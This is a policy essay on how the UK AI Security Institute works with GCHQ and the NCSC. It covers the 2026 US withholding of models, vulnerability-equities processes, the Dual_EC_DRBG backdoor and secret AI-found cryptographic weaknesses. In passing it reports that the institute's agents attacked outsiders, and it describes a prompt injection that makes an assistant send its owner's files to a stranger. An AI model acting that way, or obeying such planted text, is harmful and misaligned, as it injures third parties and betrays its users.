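The NCSC's help afterwards is the clearest public example of a signals agency making AISI's work better. With that help, AISI improved its security enough to restart most testing by 1 October, though it called this work a first phase. The help very likely made some difference, but outsiders cannot judge how much because AISI did not say which parts the NCSC contributed.

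This kind of help concerns the laboratory's security, so the NCSC can give it without knowing what AISI plans to study next. Agencies can also publish some of it. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart of GCHQ, now offers guidance called *Securing AI testing environments* on its public advice site, which a university can use as easily as a ministry.

Developers may need such help even more than testers do. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, developers cannot reasonably demand that a tester be secure against foreign spies, only that it be no easier to steal from than they are.

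### Seventeen days without new models

AISI had trouble getting access in September 2026 despite its secure premises and intelligence ties, so these are not enough on their own. It had seemed privileged in April, when it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. But the American government was taking more control over who got new models, and by July Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the government as dictating which companies could use them.

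On 9 September ITPro reported that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the first time it had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presented this as Anthropic's choice. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

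On 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI for the second time in a month. Two days later, Politico reported that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

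*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and it considered the order of testing its own decision "because they're American companies". The official did not complain about AISI's security, although the institute's agents had attacked outsiders two months earlier. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

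The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. The Straits Times ran Reuters' account of that story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to the story by then. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

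The often-quoted 17 days is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the gap for that model was probably more than a month. AISI did not lose all access, since it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, during the dispute.

No public account links intelligence ties to the loss of access or its return. Butcher, again relying on the Telegraph, credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying for the return. GCHQ may have helped. It has worked with the NSA for decades, and newspapers would be unlikely to learn of a private conversation between the two agencies. Butcher also mentions reports that the heads of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI, but they were advising their own government.

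Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States did not prevent the exclusion. The White House put its own agencies ahead of a close ally's civilian institute, and the clearances of the institute's staff do not seem to have affected the decision. Defenders can point out that the institute regained access quickly, perhaps faster than one from a country outside the Five Eyes could have, but there is no known comparable case involving such a country.

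Testers could also get access through a law requiring developers to provide it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. A British law could compel a reluctant company, but it would work less well if the American government were reluctant, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments.

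### Vetting, nationality and pay

AISI's recruitment rules suggest that most of its researchers do not need to read state secrets. In job notices from 2024 and 2025, AISI required every recruit to pass the baseline check for government staff, which covers identity, employment history, the right to work and unspent criminal convictions. It strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. Only particular posts required higher clearances, which AISI said it would mention in the job advertisement.

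Neither of these ordinary checks gives a person regular access to secret documents. In Britain that normally takes "security check" clearance, and regular access to top secret material takes "developed vetting". If AISI thought serious testing was impossible without access to intelligence, it would presumably have asked for these clearances routinely.

AISI also told applicants that it might be able to hire people from any country, and encouraged them to apply even if they did not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. GCHQ, by contrast, normally hires only British citizens. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who joined after Harvard.

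Higher clearances would shut out some of these people, at least for a time. Officials usually want about five years' residence in Britain for a security check and ten for developed vetting, because they cannot easily check someone's history abroad. A Canadian who had just finished a doctorate in Toronto could start at AISI after the baseline check but might wait years to see an NCSC file. AISI has not published how many candidates it loses this way.

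Pay is a more visible obstacle to recruitment. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff could earn at most £145,000 in 2026, and many had turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge that AISI has been good at bringing technical talent into government. Light vetting has probably helped, because requiring developed vetting for everyone would leave AISI with far fewer candidates while it still paid a fraction of what the companies pay.

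Defenders of the agencies' role can argue that if clearing AI researchers is slow and costly, AISI may do better to leave most of them uncleared and borrow a few cleared staff from the agencies. That is a practical argument for secondments and joint projects, and a fairly strong one for cyber work.

### Needing advice and giving up decisions

If all the premises held in every field, it would follow that people with the agencies' knowledge should help AISI design certain tests and interpret the results. The conclusion that agencies must "take part" is broader than the argument supports, because it also covers giving those people a say in whether AISI studies discrimination, or letting them read its research on flattering chatbots before publication.

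Courts make the same distinction. A judge may depend entirely on a police laboratory to identify the fingerprints on a knife, but that is not a reason to let the laboratory choose which cases come to trial or edit the judgment.

The agencies have a fair claim to some control over publication. If the NCSC shares a secret account of an attack with AISI, it can insist that the account stay secret, and it would soon stop sharing such accounts if AISI refused. It may also need to read any draft that draws on the account, since an outsider might not notice which harmless-looking sentence reveals the source. But this claim covers only the information the NCSC shared. It gives the NCSC no reason to hold back a model's score on The Last Ones, which a private firm helped to build, let alone a paper on alignment.

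The choice of topics is more difficult, because an agency that can see attacks coming can give useful advice about priorities. The NCSC knows how serious the cyber threat is, but whoever decides where the next five researchers should go has to compare that threat with the danger of models that deceive their operators and with other harms the NCSC has no special knowledge of.

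## The conflict between spying and protecting inside one agency

AISI can rely on the NCSC's advice only if the NCSC wants the same dangers found and fixed, which it usually does. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also hacks foreign systems, and one flaw can matter to both sides of the agency. If British hospitals and a foreign army use the same router and GCHQ discovers a flaw in it, telling the manufacturer would make the hospitals safer, but GCHQ would lose a way to read the army's messages. If GCHQ kept quiet, it could go on reading them, but anyone else who found the flaw could attack the hospitals. CSE has the same dual mission and faces the same choice.

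This conflict could persist even if AISI studied all the right subjects and published nearly everything, because GCHQ could still gain from a weakness that the public would want fixed.

AI systems have weaknesses of this kind too. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email that makes an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger. A signals agency would want to protect its own government's ministries from this attack but might want it to keep working on foreign ones. The *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* includes plans for research on "AI system vulnerabilities and exploitation", so CSE has at least thought about both uses. Many other faults create no such conflict. GCHQ gains nothing obvious from a hiring tool that marks down women, or from a model that deceives all its users, including GCHQ.

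### How GCHQ decides whether to keep a flaw

In November 2018 GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged that they did not disclose every flaw they found, and published the procedure for deciding, known as the Equities Process. An "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for state surveillance, described most of the steps in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*:

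1. An analyst at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds a flaw during operational work. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosing it is in the national interest.
2. The Equities Technical Panel, made up of experts from across the intelligence agencies, examines the flaw.
3. The Equity Board, which brings in other departments when it needs them, considers the case. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive.
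4. The Equities Oversight Committee, which the NCSC's chief executive chairs, takes any case the board passes up and checks that the process is working.

IPCO's *The Equities Process* says the test for keeping a flaw secret is whether there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit" in doing so. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer the decision to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported.

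Two kinds of flaw are exempt from GCHQ's process for deciding whether to disclose them. The first is flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC, which has promised to disclose them, as Townsend noted in an article on its bug-reporting scheme. The second is flaws that the NSA has shared with GCHQ, which carry no such promise.

The rules favour the defensive side, since the NCSC's chief executive normally makes the final decision. But that person is also a senior figure at GCHQ, and outsiders cannot see how often those decisions favour defence. SecurityWeek found no public requirement for GCHQ to report on its decisions. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told the magazine that agencies should at least publish how many flaws they disclose and how many they keep. That seems right, because a foreign spy would learn very little from the totals alone.

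IPCO oversees the Equities Process and has had a legal duty to do so since December 2022. It is a real check with access to secret material, but its resources are stretched. In 2019 its inspectors observed one meeting of the Equity Board. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among eight duties IPCO has taken on since 2017 without extra money, and IPCO's budget for 2025–26 was about 4% lower than the year before.

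Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended keeping the two missions together. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would hear about fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good argument against simply splitting GCHQ in two, but it depends on the NCSC often getting its way inside GCHQ. The missing totals would help to show whether it does.

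When an agency keeps a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it, others can end up exploiting it too. Someone stole EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017. Other attackers then built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England that May. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the victims' slowness to install it was also to blame.

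### Canada's version

CSE's Equities Management Framework is similar, but differs in who settles disagreements. A technical panel assesses each flaw and makes a recommendation to a review board. Two directors general, one from the Cyber Centre and one from the signals intelligence side, co-chair the board, which also includes the federal police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the domestic intelligence agency. If the board cannot agree, the case goes to the heads of the two sides, and if they cannot agree, to the chief of CSE, who is responsible for both missions. In Britain, the head of the defensive arm has the tie-breaking vote.

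CSE publishes the factors it weighs, including how many Canadians use the technology, how much skill an attacker would need, how much damage an attack could do, and whether CSE could get the same intelligence another way. It reviews every decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. The *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet* states that CSE discloses flaws in most cases and that McAfee and Microsoft publicly credited it for doing so in 2018.

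The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog that can see CSE's secret files, told CSE in September 2023 that it was reviewing the framework. NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025) contains the letters that opened the review but no findings.

### If an AI evaluation finds a flaw

An AI evaluation could easily produce a case for these procedures. Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model, and the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a file-sharing program that thousands of organisations use. AISI's cyber team learns of it at once, and the model's developer may too if the test ran on its computers. Whether and how GCHQ hears about the flaw determines who decides what to do about it.

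AISI might tell the program's maker directly and publish the details once a fix was available. It might instead report the flaw to the NCSC, whose promise to disclose reported flaws should lead to the same result. Either way, AISI could say before the fix that the model had found a serious flaw in widely used software, without naming the program.

A joint project would be a harder case, because the published descriptions do not make clear whether the process would apply. If a GCHQ officer were working beside AISI's team when the model found the flaw, GCHQ might regard it as its own staff's discovery. IPCO's description of the process covers flaws that analysts find "at GCHQ or elsewhere within government", and AISI is part of the government. But testing a model is not an intelligence operation in the ordinary sense, so AISI could reasonably argue that the process did not apply.

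If GCHQ's reading won out, the Equity Board would decide, and AISI would have no guaranteed seat on it. AISI could not name the program while GCHQ kept the flaw. It could probably still publish the model's score, but even that might need care. If AISI announced that a model had found ten new flaws and software makers repaired only nine, a foreign agency would have good reason to look for the tenth.

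By the agencies' own criteria, a flaw that an AI model finds is usually a poor one to keep secret. A secret flaw is most useful when few others have the skill to find it, and once the model is on sale, many people can use it to search the same program. GCHQ would therefore give up only a short-lived advantage by disclosing the flaw. An agency that can hold back the model itself, as the NSA reportedly has at times, has more reason to keep the flaw secret because others will take longer to find it, but AISI and GCHQ have no power to hold back a model.

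There is no publicly known case of GCHQ or CSE keeping secret a flaw that an AI institute had found, though such a case would probably leave no public sign.

### The random-number standard

The main precedent for a signals agency misusing its influence over a civilian technical body is the NSA's promotion of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. NIST, the US standards body, included the method in a standard it published in 2006 (Special Publication 800-90). Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

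The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be "multiplied" by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from the result to find the number is practically impossible for an ordinary computer. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. Its random output is most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *s*Q, and its next secret number is the horizontal coordinate of *s*P.

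This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose the person who chose them knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person sees the output, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator left out, and so recovers *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

and *s*P contains the generator's next secret number. From then on the person can predict everything it produces, while to everyone else the numbers still look random.

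The NSA supplied P and Q. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked in 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, a contractor working on the standard, replied that Q could have been generated in a more open way, but that the NSA had rejected this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST published the standard anyway. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible back door in 2007, but NIST left the method in place.

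NIST told people to stop using the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. One of them, an NSA budget request, listed influencing commercial encryption standards among the agency's aims. NIST removed the generator from its standard over the next two years. The NSA has never admitted that it knew *d*, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output, and no public evidence proves that it used the number. But in 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, called the agency's failure to drop the generator after 2007 regrettable.

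Someone other than its creator can exploit a secret weakness. Juniper used the method in its network equipment with a different Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q in Juniper's code with another, which probably let the intruder read traffic that customers thought was private.

In 2014 NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reviewed what had happened with help from seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2004 NIST had the expertise to ask the right question but lacked the independence to insist on an answer. American law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee did not ask NIST to stop.

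The parallel with AISI is only partial. AISI does not write standards that companies must build into their products, so bad advice from GCHQ could not put a back door into millions of computers that way. But it could leave a gap in AISI's tests. If GCHQ suggested which weaknesses to look for and left out one it was using, AISI might tell the public that a model had done well without knowing what the tests had missed. There is no evidence that this has happened.

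### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

A new case in the United States raises the same suspicion about the NSA. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms.

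The next day VandeHei reported in Axios that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on such research.

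A protective agency would have had good reasons to act this way. If the companies' work could lead to a method for breaking widely used encryption, a thief could use it to do enormous harm before anyone had replaced the affected systems. The NSA also issued a public warning on 2 December, urging owners of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. VandeHei reported that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the advice. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would be unlikely to publicly urge people to abandon the systems that contain them.

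A self-interested agency might also have asked for a pause. The NSA reads foreign communications, and a weakness known only to the US government and a few American companies would be extremely valuable to it. A pause would make others less likely to discover and publish the weakness. The warning in December would not remove all of this value, because better encryption cannot protect messages the NSA has already recorded.

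Remarks by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, fit both readings. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said the threat would remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers, but a weakness that only other states could use is also the kind a signals agency would most like to have.

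The secrecy itself does not settle the question, because a careful defender would withhold only the findings that affect working systems. When Anthropic found ways to attack other cryptographic methods in July, it published them (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose to restrict access to the new findings.

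Several facts would help to tell the two readings apart:

- **The date of discovery.** If the government knew for a few weeks, it probably needed the time to prepare a warning. A delay of five months would need more explaining. The companies have declined to publish exact dates.
- **Who learned the details.** A protective agency would quickly and confidentially tell the people who maintain the affected systems which algorithms to replace.
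- **What the pause covered.** Asking companies to stop developing attacks is easier to justify than asking them not to warn the makers of vulnerable products.
- **What the NSA did meanwhile.** If it carried on with the same research itself, or used the weaknesses to read messages, its request was at least partly self-interested.

NIST's conduct is one of the more worrying signs. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) noted that NIST, which is in charge of civilian encryption standards, had issued only one statement, which named no algorithms and did not appear on its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and the outside experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. The US centre is part of NIST and had heard from the companies, so NIST probably wasn't silent out of ignorance. The 2014 reviewers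 had wanted NIST to be able to speak on this subject with its own authority.

The public warning makes it more likely that the NSA was trying to protect networks in December. There is too little evidence to tell whether protection motivated the earlier pause. The motives could also have been mixed, since an agency can sincerely want to protect American networks and still spy on foreign ones for as long as it can.

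In their statement, the companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. On that view, even a well-meant pause could leave the public less safe, unless the fear of theft was well founded.

Britain had little control over this. Whitehouse told reporters that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". Since GCHQ's Equities Process exempts flaws that the NSA has shared, the Equity Board probably never decided whether the British public should know more. Canada's framework treats an ally's earlier assessment as only one factor, so CSE can still make its own decision.

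### Testing AI and using it

Signals agencies also want to use AI, which gives them a stake in the results of tests. CSE's linguists already use it to translate intercepted messages, and its cyber defenders use it to spot malicious software. In its strategy, CSE also plans to explore AI for foreign cyber operations. It hopes to engage the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the National Research Council, which are learning to test models' safety. This is the clearest public link between CSE and the institute, but it is only a stated intention. If it leads to joint work, the institute may test models that CSE wants to deploy.

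Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research body on AI and power, raised this danger when AISI changed its name in February 2025. She welcomed the possibility of AISI examining military uses of AI, but warned that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could give defence systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical systems, kept separate from industry partnerships.

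Her statement was about AISI's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, not with GCHQ, but her reasoning applies to any part of the state that wants to use what it tests. AISI's founding plan ruled out certifying systems as safe, but an official who wants to buy a model could still present an AISI report with no alarming findings as if it were a certificate of safety.

Defenders can answer that an agency which depends on a system has much more reason to look for its faults than a company selling one. If a model mistranslates a message, CSE may miss an attack or warn ministers about one that nobody is planning. CSE's linguists therefore check machine translations before anyone uses them in a decision or a report. When its own software flags a file that commercial antivirus programs classify as harmless, CSE checks later whether those programs have since started flagging it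 too.

This argument is strongest when the agency itself suffers from a fault and notices it. A traveller whom a model wrongly links to a terrorist group may be refused a visa without learning why, and the agency may never discover the mistake. Time pressure also weakens the argument. CSE's chief, Caroline Xavier, promised rigorous testing in her introduction to the strategy but also wrote that "we simply cannot afford to wait or we will be left behind".

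An agency can also have a reason to find faults without having a reason to report them. If CSE discovered a phrase that made a popular model hand over its user's files, it could block the phrase in its own copy and try it on a foreign ministry that used the same model. CSE's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that lets an unauthorised person access a system's information, so the phrase should go to its review board, where the Canadian institute has no seat.

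## Ways to use intelligence expertise while keeping research independent

An institute can take a signals agency's help without letting the agency run its research, because testing a model involves four decisions that different people can make:

1. who chooses the questions;
2. who runs the tests;
3. who sees the raw results;
4. who decides what to publish.

Suppose AISI's director wants to know whether a new model could help someone shut down a power station. An NCSC officer helps design a realistic test, and AISI's staff run it. The officer then reads all the results and checks the draft report for secrets before AISI publishes it. AISI gets the NCSC's expertise, but the NCSC does not choose the subject and can remove only its own information from the report.

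### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Chooses the questions | Runs the tests | Sees the raw results | Decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute with agency support (Britain) | Ministers and AISI, with advice from security officials and others | AISI, sometimes with partners | AISI, the developer and certain government agencies | AISI and ministers, within limits that companies and agencies set |
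| Two separate streams (Canada) | Academics in one, the government in the other | Academics in one, the National Research Council in the other | Each stream's researchers, and probably officials in the government's stream | Probably the academics in one and the government in the other |
| Classified process led by security bodies (United States) | The president, then the NSA and two other bodies | Government agencies | Officials with clearances, and anyone they choose to tell | In practice, the White House |
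| Independent evaluators under contract (METR at Anthropic) | METR, within its agreed access | METR | METR and Anthropic | METR, after any narrow redactions that Anthropic requires |

The British arrangement brings secret knowledge into a civilian laboratory that can still hire foreigners and publish papers. But much depends on the choices of whoever is in office. According to the transcript posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs that AISI's letter about losing control of AI had arrived the day before and that he would publish it that afternoon. A prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private.

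Canada has less of this mixing but a firmer barrier between government and academic research. Even if CSE came to dominate the government's stream, it would have no obvious way to change what CIFAR-funded professors study. But those professors are also unlikely to get secret advice or unreleased models, so separation suits research on dialects better than research on weapons. The barrier also protects only the research that the academics' budget pays for, and ministers can cut that budget.

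The American process can use any secret the agencies hold, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* described both assessing models and choosing trusted partners as internal processes of government agencies. If a model passes, the public cannot tell whether it passed because it was safe, because the test was poor or because the White House wanted a quick approval.

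METR's arrangement settles the right to publish before anyone knows the results, which makes it harder to suppress unfavorable ones. But a "narrow" redaction can still remove the most important lines, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report did.

AISI and the NCSC could adopt something similar without a new law. A published agreement might let the NCSC remove only information it had supplied, give it 30 days to do so, and allow AISI to tell readers that something had been removed. Someone outside both bodies should settle disputes, because an agency that wants information withheld should not be the only judge of whether a removal is narrow enough.

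### What the Commons committee recommended

On 18 November 2026 the committee that Byrne chairs, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on the wider system. The report called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company thinks its model is safe and public testers disagree.

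The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each. Several bear directly on testing:

- AISI has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently, and companies do not have to prove safety before release.
- Companies do not have to report incidents.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

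The other gaps concerned definitions of acceptable risk, models that companies use internally, irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also suggested that Britain might need to place a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

None of the ten gaps concerns the intelligence agencies. Closing them would make AISI less dependent on AI companies but would resolve few questions about its dealings with GCHQ. The most relevant gap is whistleblower protection. British employment law protects most civil servants who report wrongdoing, but it doesn't cover GCHQ staff or anyone whose disclosure is itself a crime. An AISI researcher who believed that GCHQ had suppressed a finding would therefore take a serious risk by revealing any secret intelligence behind it.

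The government normally has two months to answer a Commons committee, so a formal reply is not due until January 2027. Burnham replied informally on 30 November, telling MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing risks, and might work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed the principle and raised Anthropic's redactions. Burnham responded by describing his conversations with the companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed.

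According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he thought international principles should come first and did not promise a law, and the government had set no timetable for a British AI bill. Meanwhile, the Prime Minister's Office was offering AISI's help with independent evaluations, which companies can decline.

Still, ministers' position has shifted somewhat. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that most AI should be regulated where people use it, according to UK Parliament. By 23 September 2026 Narayan (2026) had told Byrne that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Three weeks later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess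 the risks of their own products. Like the committee, he was referring to independence from the companies, and he did not discuss independence from other parts of the state.

### Legal powers and the companies' goodwill

A legal power to demand models could make companies less helpful. AISI now gets things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as model versions with safeguards switched off and informal answers from the people who built them. A company facing a legal demand might respond through its lawyers, provide only what the law required, and do so as late as the law allowed.

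This is a reasonable worry, but goodwill already proved unreliable when the White House intervened in September 2026. A law might not have solved that problem either, because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could require access before a model is sold in the country, but that would give it much less leverage over a model that a company had not yet decided to sell there.

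A centre with legal powers also needs the staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require the US centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute also warned about vague definitions. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

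Ministers could limit the harm to cooperation by giving a regulator the power to demand a model, while AISI continued to do the testing. The regulator would use the power only when voluntary access failed. Companies might still be a little more guarded than they are now, because they would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

A law could also protect AISI without giving it power over companies, and this protection matters more for the dispute about GCHQ. Ministers created AISI by their own decision, and they renamed it and dropped bias from its work in a single announcement. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is better protected. It relies heavily on tax and benefits officials for data and modelling, much as AISI relies on the NCSC for knowledge of attacks. But a 2011 Act gives it complete discretion over how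 it does its job, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint its chair.

Under similar rules, ministers would have had to persuade MPs that Beaumont was the right person to run AISI. The comparison has limits, since economic forecasts do not help anyone build a weapon and ministers can still cut the budget of a body established in law. But it shows that an organisation can depend on officials' expertise without letting those officials decide its conclusions.

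### A duty to publish

The American centre's experience is the best argument for putting publication into law. Officials reportedly stopped its public reports with an instruction, and a British minister could already give AISI the same instruction. If AISI had a statutory duty to publish, a minister who wanted to stop its reports would need Parliament's agreement or would have to break the law.

A workable duty would cover findings and general methods, but not dangerous details. For each model on public sale, AISI could have to publish, within perhaps three months of testing it:

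- the model's name and the kinds of risk it tested;
- the number of attempts, the results and how uncertain they are;
- a description of the method that is good enough for experts to criticise;
- the reason for each omission, whether state secrets, commercial confidence or help to attackers.

The prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, any weapons instructions and the NCSC's intelligence would be left out. AISI has been testing roughly 15 systems a year, so the extra paperwork should be manageable.

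Companies might object that they lent a model for private testing. Limiting the duty to models already on sale would partly address this objection, because the public can test those too. AISI could also repeat its main tests on the released version, so that the published result would not depend on confidential access.

A harder problem is that people may avoid tests whose results they would have to publish. If AISI feared upsetting a company or an agency, it could call an evaluation "exploratory" to avoid the duty to publish. The law would need to cover every evaluation that AISI reported to a minister or another public body, whatever AISI called it. It would also need to specify how the duty fits with section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act, or officials might argue that any test with some link to GCHQ was exempt.

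Britain has already run something similar with a signals agency in charge. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, paid for a laboratory in Banbury where staff with developed vetting examined its equipment. A board chaired by a GCHQ official, and later by the NCSC's chief executive, oversaw the laboratory. From 2015 it published annual reports that named the company and described the general faults in its software without explaining how to exploit them. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. A year later it attributed the defects to poor engineering and said the NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

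GCHQ's involvement does not have to prevent blunt public findings. But Huawei was a foreign company that many British politicians already distrusted. AISI would need more courage to publish an equally harsh verdict on an American developer whose next model it hoped to see.

Without any change in the law, AISI could publish its staff numbers and spending by research area, and a list of its joint projects with the NCSC showing who proposed each one. Annual figures would not help attackers, and they would show whether cyber work was growing at the expense of alignment. This is the easiest reform, and it would probably do more to settle the argument over AISI's priorities than any of the others.

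### Reviewers with clearances

Some of AISI's work will have to stay secret, and outside scientists with security clearances could check that part. They would read the unpublished portion of the research agenda, the tests and the agencies' requests to remove material. They could then report publicly on whether the science was sound and the secrecy justified, without revealing secret details.

A 2016 review of British surveillance powers shows that such a report can be informative. Andy Burnham, then Labour's shadow home secretary, had pressed for an independent examination of the agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws, carried it out with three colleagues. All four had security clearances, and they examined about 60 case studies based on secret material. Anderson published his conclusion that the agencies had shown a need for three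 of the four powers but had not yet proven the case for the fourth, large-scale hacking.

Suitable reviewers are hard to find because many people with both the clearance and the technical knowledge have worked for an agency. One of Anderson's three colleagues had been a senior technologist at GCHQ. Vetting rules also count against scientists who have recently lived abroad, including many of the best alignment researchers. A government could punish a reviewer for an awkward report by withdrawing their clearance, so reviewers would need fixed terms and protection against removal without good cause.

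Reviewers with security clearances are most useful for research on biological weapons and cyberattacks. For research on alignment or persuasion, AISI can publish enough detail for other scientists to repeat the experiments, which tests the findings better than having a few people review them in secret.

### A separate body for societal harms

Moving social research into a separate organisation with its own budget and purpose would protect it from security priorities, because it would not have to compete with cyber teams for staff. The nearest proposal is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for a single regulator. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the regulator was meant to cover the whole AI supply chain. The government replied on 20 November, six days late, and Business Quarter reported that the reply emphasised the role of existing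 regulators.

A separate body would solve one problem but could lack early access to frontier models, which goes to AISI. Ofcom already relies on AISI for insight into these models. Without access, a new body would mostly study products after their public release. That is adequate for a benefits office's fraud system, but less so for a new chatbot that a hundred million people may start using in its first month.

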